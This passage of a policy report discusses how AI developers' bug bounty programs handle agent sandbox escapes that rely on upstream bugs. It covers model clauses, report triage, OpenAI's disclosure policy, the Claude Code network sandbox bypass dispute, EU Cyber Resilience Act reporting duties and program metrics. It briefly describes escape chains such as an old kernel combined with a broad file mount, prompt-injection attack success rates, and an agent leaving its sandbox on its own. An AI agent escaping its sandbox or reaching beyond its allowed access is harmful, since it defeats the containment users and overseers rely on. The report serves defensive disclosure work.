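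> 5. Tell us the affected version, the settings that leave the route open and what an agent could reach through it. If that evidence is enough, please don't build an exploit. We won't pay extra for one.
> 6. If you need to demonstrate the escape, do the minimum that proves it and stop at a harmless marker file.
> 7. Use only your own accounts and machines. Don't open, copy or change anyone else's data. If you come across any, stop and tell us.
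> 8. If the upstream bug isn't public, report it to its maintainers before you report it to us.
> 9. We won't take legal action over good-faith research that follows these rules. We can't give you permission to test another company's systems.

Clause 5 departs from common practice. Anthropic asks for a working proof of concept with every submission, and OpenAI now multiplies the reward for high-quality reports. According to Pogorelec, OpenAI's reason is that a reliable proof of concept isolates the bug, shows when someone can exploit it and demonstrates the damage. That reason is persuasive for an unknown flaw, but if a kernel bug already has a public exploit, the developer's engineers can test it themselves. A bonus would then mostly pay people to adapt the exploit to a particular agent.

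Google's open-source rules show how a developer can reward serious findings without asking researchers to carry out damaging attacks. The reviewers base the reward on the most dangerous attack they can think of, even if the researcher hadn't considered it. A researcher who reports an old kernel and a broad file mount therefore doesn't need to go through the files that the mount exposes.

Version and configuration evidence has to come from the product itself. The scanner notice listed versions but didn't include settings or show how the agent could reach the vulnerable code, so it would fail clause 5. A report of the unused setting would pass if it showed that the setting was off in the current release and that the agent could reach the vulnerable part of the kernel.

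This evidence won't be enough when the escape depends on which actions the model takes. The 50% success threshold in OpenAI's safety program could exclude less reliable attacks that are easy to retry. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, a practitioner's blog post, suggests asking for the model version, the settings, the success rate over at least 20 attempts and a log of one full success. Twenty attempts is on the low side, because an attack that works 8% of the time would fail all 20 about 19% of the time. Most sandbox escapes don't need a success rate, because the researcher can tell the agent what to run.

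Clause 7 is close to Anthropic's existing rules, which forbid retaining any data or exploiting a flaw more than is needed to prove it. Researchers testing a local agent can meet these limits fairly easily with a spare computer and made-up files. A hosted agent is harder to test safely, since someone who escapes its sandbox may land on a server that holds other customers' work. The developer could set aside a test server. If it doesn't, researchers should stop once they have evidence that the sandbox can be escaped.

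Clause 8 follows HackerOne's standards, under which researchers should report a new flaw to the component's owner first. They should share it with other programs only when the exploit details are public, a patch is available, or they have coordinated with the owner or HackerOne. Researchers shouldn't have a reason to bypass the owner to get the first-notice fee, because the deadline in clause 4 doesn't start until a fix or a block exists.

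Mozilla offers slightly more than the model wording of clause 9. It can't stop another company from suing a researcher, but it promises to make clear to a court that it authorized the research on its own systems. That might reassure someone testing a sandbox made of several companies' software.

A developer that adopts a clause like this must also decide how to treat reports it already has. HackerOne doesn't let customers narrow their commitments retroactively, and Anthropic applies the policy that was in force when the researcher disclosed the flaw. OpenAI went further when it raised its rewards, applying the new amounts to reports it hadn't yet paid for and making up the difference on bounties from the previous 30 days.

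Programs on HackerOne should explain the clause too. Under HackerOne's default standards, a program should pay when a report about someone else's component leads it to change a setting or patch early. A program can document exceptions, which take precedence, but HackerOne asks for a detailed rationale. Anthropic, which runs its bounty there, gives no reason for its 7-day or 30-day clause, while Intigriti explains its own clause in one sentence.

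## Handling a report that relies on an upstream bug

Under the model clause, a developer promises to fix or block an escape within 3 or 14 days. Once a report arrives, staff have to confirm the impact, identify who owns each part of the chain, check that the upstream maintainers know about the bug, block the route, ship a rebuilt component, decide the reward, tell users and agree on a publication date. Several of these steps can overlap, and staff shouldn't wait for the reward decision before blocking the route.

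### From the report to a working fix

Staff should first test the escape, or check the submitted evidence, on the release that users have. They can easily test on an engineer's own machine instead, where the kernel may be newer than the one in the shipped virtual machine image. If the escape fails there, staff will close a valid report because they can't reproduce it. A developer that makes this mistake will end up reopening closed reports. Staff may also rate the upstream bug instead of its effect on the product. If the developer's severity ratings always match the published kernel scores, probably nobody is working out what the agent could reach.

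Each link in the chain then needs its own entry in the developer's tracking system, with an owner and a deadline. A report like SharedRoot needs at least three entries, for the kernel bug, the kernel version in the image and the broad file connection. If the only entry is titled "kernel bug", somebody will probably close it when the patched kernel arrives, without fixing the file connection. The developer will discover the mistake when someone later reports reaching the same files.

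If a bug has been in the news, staff can usually find the fix or the maintainers' notice within minutes, which confirms that the maintainers know about it. A report is harder to handle when it contains a variant the published fix doesn't cover. If staff assume everything in the report is already public, nobody tells the maintainers about the variant, and the escape still works after the upstream fix.

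A temporary block can be too broad or too narrow. Docker's first response to Copy Fail broke networking for older programs, and users who lose a feature may turn the protection off or return to an old version. Staff should watch for complaints and downgrades. A block that is too narrow stops the researcher's exact demonstration but not a slight variation of it. Staff should ask the researcher, who is well placed to check for this, to retest.

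The old virtual machine image may stay on the user's disk after the rebuilt component ships, and staff can detect this only by counting the image versions in use. They should also repeat the original test on the public download, since a fix in the source code can be missing from the release.

The developer can decide the reward as soon as it knows the impact and who owns each link in the chain. Deciding the reward shouldn't end the repair work, as happened when AMD's program rejected a report on its updater. The reply to the researcher should name the rule that applied, give the date of any earlier finding and state whether a fix is coming. If many researchers appeal against the same rule, its wording is probably unclear.

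### OpenAI's policy on other people's software

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets out what the company does when it finds a flaw in software it doesn't maintain. A security engineer reviews each finding, including those from automated systems, before OpenAI reports it privately to the vendor or maintainers, normally through their own channel. OpenAI generally doesn't take part in their bounties. A member of its disclosure team also checks whether OpenAI uses the affected code and, if so, alerts the relevant teams. Without this check, a developer could help fix a kernel bug but keep running its own agents on the old kernel.

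OpenAI doesn't commit to strict publication dates. It usually waits for the maintainers' consent, but it may publish without it if attackers are already using the flaw, the maintainers can't be reached or don't act, disclosure is essential to protect people, or the law requires it. Project Zero's 90-day limit is easier to plan around. OpenAI's approach gives volunteer maintainers more time if they need it, but other companies that depend on the same code can't tell how long they may remain exposed.

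The policy covers flaws that OpenAI discovers, but doesn't settle what happens when an outsider reports an escape to OpenAI that relies on an unpublished kernel bug. The model clause makes the researcher responsible for telling the maintainers. The developer should still ask when the researcher told them, because otherwise each may assume that the other has.

### The Claude Code dispute

In spring 2026 Anthropic and a security researcher, Aonan Guan, disagreed about a flaw in Claude Code's network sandbox. The dispute shows how closing a duplicate report and telling users about a flaw can go wrong. It has no bearing on whether upstream bugs should earn rewards, because the flaw was in Anthropic's own code.

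According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Guan reported on 3 April that an attacker could bypass the sandbox's network restrictions and potentially steal data. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate. It later said that its security team had already found the flaw, published a fix on 27 March and shipped it in version 2.1.88 on 31 March. Guan says the fix came in version 2.1.90, in April. He objects that Anthropic issued no CVE record and didn't mention the flaw in its release notes, although he says it had been in the product since 20 October 2025.

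Anthropic has the better argument about the reward. A public code change dated a week before the report is stronger evidence of prior knowledge than a private record would be. But "duplicate" is a poor label for a flaw that the developer's own staff found and fixed. Anthropic's bounty policy, published in May, pays only the first report received when duplicates occur and doesn't mention internal findings. A label such as "fixed before your report", with the version number and date, would be clearer and would give a researcher who disputes the version something specific to check.

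Guan has the better argument about users, who need the same information no matter who found the flaw. Updating protects them from then on, but anyone who relied on the sandbox during those five months may also need to check whether data was stolen and replace exposed passwords or keys. They won't know to do this unless Anthropic tells them.

The corrected code was public four days before the fixed version shipped, so a skilled attacker could have learned of the flaw from it, though ordinary users were unlikely to read it. The usual argument for staying quiet, that a notice helps attackers target people who haven't updated, is therefore weak here.

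Anthropic had published a notice about an earlier flaw that left the network sandbox unenforced in some configurations. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* (2025) lists the flaw under the name of a software library inside Claude Code. Guan complains that most Claude Code users have never heard of this library, so an affected team "had no way to know the sandbox was effectively off". For another flaw, CVE-2026-25725, Anthropic issued a notice under Claude Code's name, and GitLab tells users to upgrade to version 2.1.2 or later. Anthropic can therefore notify users under the product's name, but it seems to do so inconsistently.

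Users have a harder time telling whether a bug affects them when it is upstream. Office workers can't learn from a Linux kernel CVE record that an application on their Mac contains the affected kernel. In its own notice, the developer should name the product and affected versions, explain what an agent could have reached, and tell users what to do besides updating. If users are asking the support desk whether a news story applies to them, the notice was late or unclear.

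Researchers also need a publication date. Anthropic asks them not to disclose a flaw until it gives written permission, and its policy sets no deadline for giving it. A long wait protects users less when the upstream bug is public, because anyone can rediscover the rest of the chain. When it confirms the report, the developer could propose a date that gives users a few weeks to install the fix, and agree with the researcher on what happens if the fix is late.

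### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

Some of these steps are becoming legal duties in the European Union. The Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) sets security requirements for connected hardware and software sold in the EU, wherever the manufacturer is based. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of its other requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

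The Act covers software that users obtain and run on their own systems. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, summarizes the European Commission's July 2026 guidance as including an app that someone installs on a phone but generally excluding one they use only through a browser. A free app can count if the company uses it to make money from other services. The guidance isn't legally binding, but applied to agents it suggests the following:

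| Type of agent | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| Local agent that the user installs | Yes, including components the developer ships with it |
| Installed app that runs tasks on the developer's servers | The app, yes; the servers probably, if the app can't perform one of its functions without them |
| Hosted agent used only through a browser | Generally not, though other EU rules cover many cloud services |
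| Agent in a closed research environment | No, because nobody has placed it on the market |

The reporting duties cover local agents, including versions already on the market and versions the developer no longer supports. One of the two kinds of event that manufacturers must report is an actively exploited vulnerability. A vulnerability meets that definition only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission, so a researcher's demonstration on her own laptop doesn't count.

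The second kind is a severe incident affecting the product's security. An agent that leaves its sandbox without an attacker's help might not qualify as a malicious actor, but its escape could still be a severe incident, because the definition includes incidents that harm, or could harm, a product's ability to protect important data. The Act also requires manufacturers to say whether they suspect a malicious cause, which implies that an incident doesn't need one.

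For either kind, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware of the event, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due within a month after the 72-hour notification. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. Failure to report can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Addleshaw Goddard.

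A developer has to report an upstream bug only if attackers have exploited it in the developer's own product. If criminals use a new kernel bug against web servers, the developer of a local agent with the same kernel doesn't have to report anything yet. A listing in CISA's catalog wouldn't change that by itself. The developer could report voluntarily, but ENISA's reporting platform did not accept voluntary reports as of mid-October.

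Bounty staff need to know these rules because the first evidence of an attack may arrive in a report they are about to reject. A bounty exclusion doesn't change the 24-hour deadline. The Commission starts the countdown when an initial assessment gives the manufacturer reasonable certainty, so an unread report may not trigger it. Still, Anthropic allows itself three business days to acknowledge a submission, and one that arrives on a Friday evening could wait until Wednesday. A developer would do better to check new reports for signs of real attacks every day, including weekends. It should also record when it reached its conclusion, because ENISA's platform doesn't record when a manufacturer became aware of exploitation (cyberresilienceact.eu, *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance*, 2026).

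From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component of its product must report the flaw to the component's maintainer, fix or otherwise address it without delay, and share any code written to fix it. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the manufacturer can skip the upstream report if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows about the flaw. It could usually confirm this for a published kernel bug, but it would still have to protect its own users.

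These duties apply to components "integrated in" the product, which clearly include the Linux kernel in local Cowork's virtual machine. Seatbelt probably doesn't count because it comes with macOS, but the developer must still assess the risks of the environment its agent runs in.

Manufacturers will also have to publish information about flaws they have fixed, including which product is affected, how severe the flaw is and what users should do. In justified cases, they may delay this until users have had a chance to update. If the duty had applied to Claude Code in spring 2026, Anthropic would have had to publish a notice about the flaw Guan reported, whether or not his report was a duplicate. A notice naming only the library might not have been enough.

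The duty may not apply to every agent immediately. Products on the market before 11 December 2027 generally come under the wider requirements only after a substantial modification. The law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that an update can qualify if it changes the product's purpose or significantly alters its security risks. An ordinary security patch usually wouldn't qualify, but agents gain new abilities so often that most will probably receive a qualifying update before long.

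### Measuring whether the clause works

Five measures can show a developer whether its clause and its handling of reports are working.

| Measure | How to count it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Days from upstream fix to shipped product | From the first fix for the version in use to the developer's public release | The slowest cases miss the published deadline |
| Valid reports closed as out of scope | A second reviewer rechecks a random sample | Some of the escapes still work |
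| Duplicates by cause | Separate repeated upstream bugs, repeated mistakes by the developer, and internal findings | Many reports describe one unrepaired mistake, or internal findings have no dated record |
| Reports just after a grace period ends | Compare the first eligible week with the weeks around it | Reports jump in the first eligible week |
| Flaws first learned of from publication | Count published escapes that nobody had reported to the developer | The authors cite an exclusion as their reason for not reporting |

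A developer that uses a median for the first measure should also track the age of its oldest unshipped fix, because a median can hide a long delay. For example, if a developer ships nine upstream fixes in 4 days each and still hasn't shipped a tenth after 60 days, the median is 4 days with or without the tenth. For hosted agents, the count of days should end when the last server has the fix.

Rechecking closed reports takes time, so most developers will have to rely on a sample. If a reviewer rechecks 50 of 400 closed reports and finds that 2 were valid, the best estimate for all 400 is 16, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to about 55. The sample is still worth taking because the developer can fix the flaw described in each valid report.

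Separating duplicates by cause matters because each cause needs a different response. The developer should respond to repeated reports of one kernel bug with quicker checks, and to repeated reports of one broad file connection by repairing it. Guan's report would count as an internal finding. Many internal findings could mean that the developer's staff are good at finding flaws, or that they write their records after the reports arrive, and the dates on the records should show which.

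A conditional grace period ends on a different day for each bug, so the developer has to compare reports by the number of days since each bug's period ended. If three reports arrive in a typical week but 12 arrive in the first eligible week, that would suggest researchers are holding findings back. A few of the 12 may come from researchers who started testing only when the reward became available. Asking all of them when they found the escape would help to distinguish those researchers from the ones who waited to report.

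SharedRoot wouldn't count as an unreported escape, because Accomplish AI reported it before publishing. Developers should separately count findings that researchers published after a rejection, since those suggest a problem with the decision to reject the report rather than with the exclusion. Having no unreported escapes is a good sign only if valid reports are still arriving. If there are no valid reports either, researchers may have stopped testing the product.
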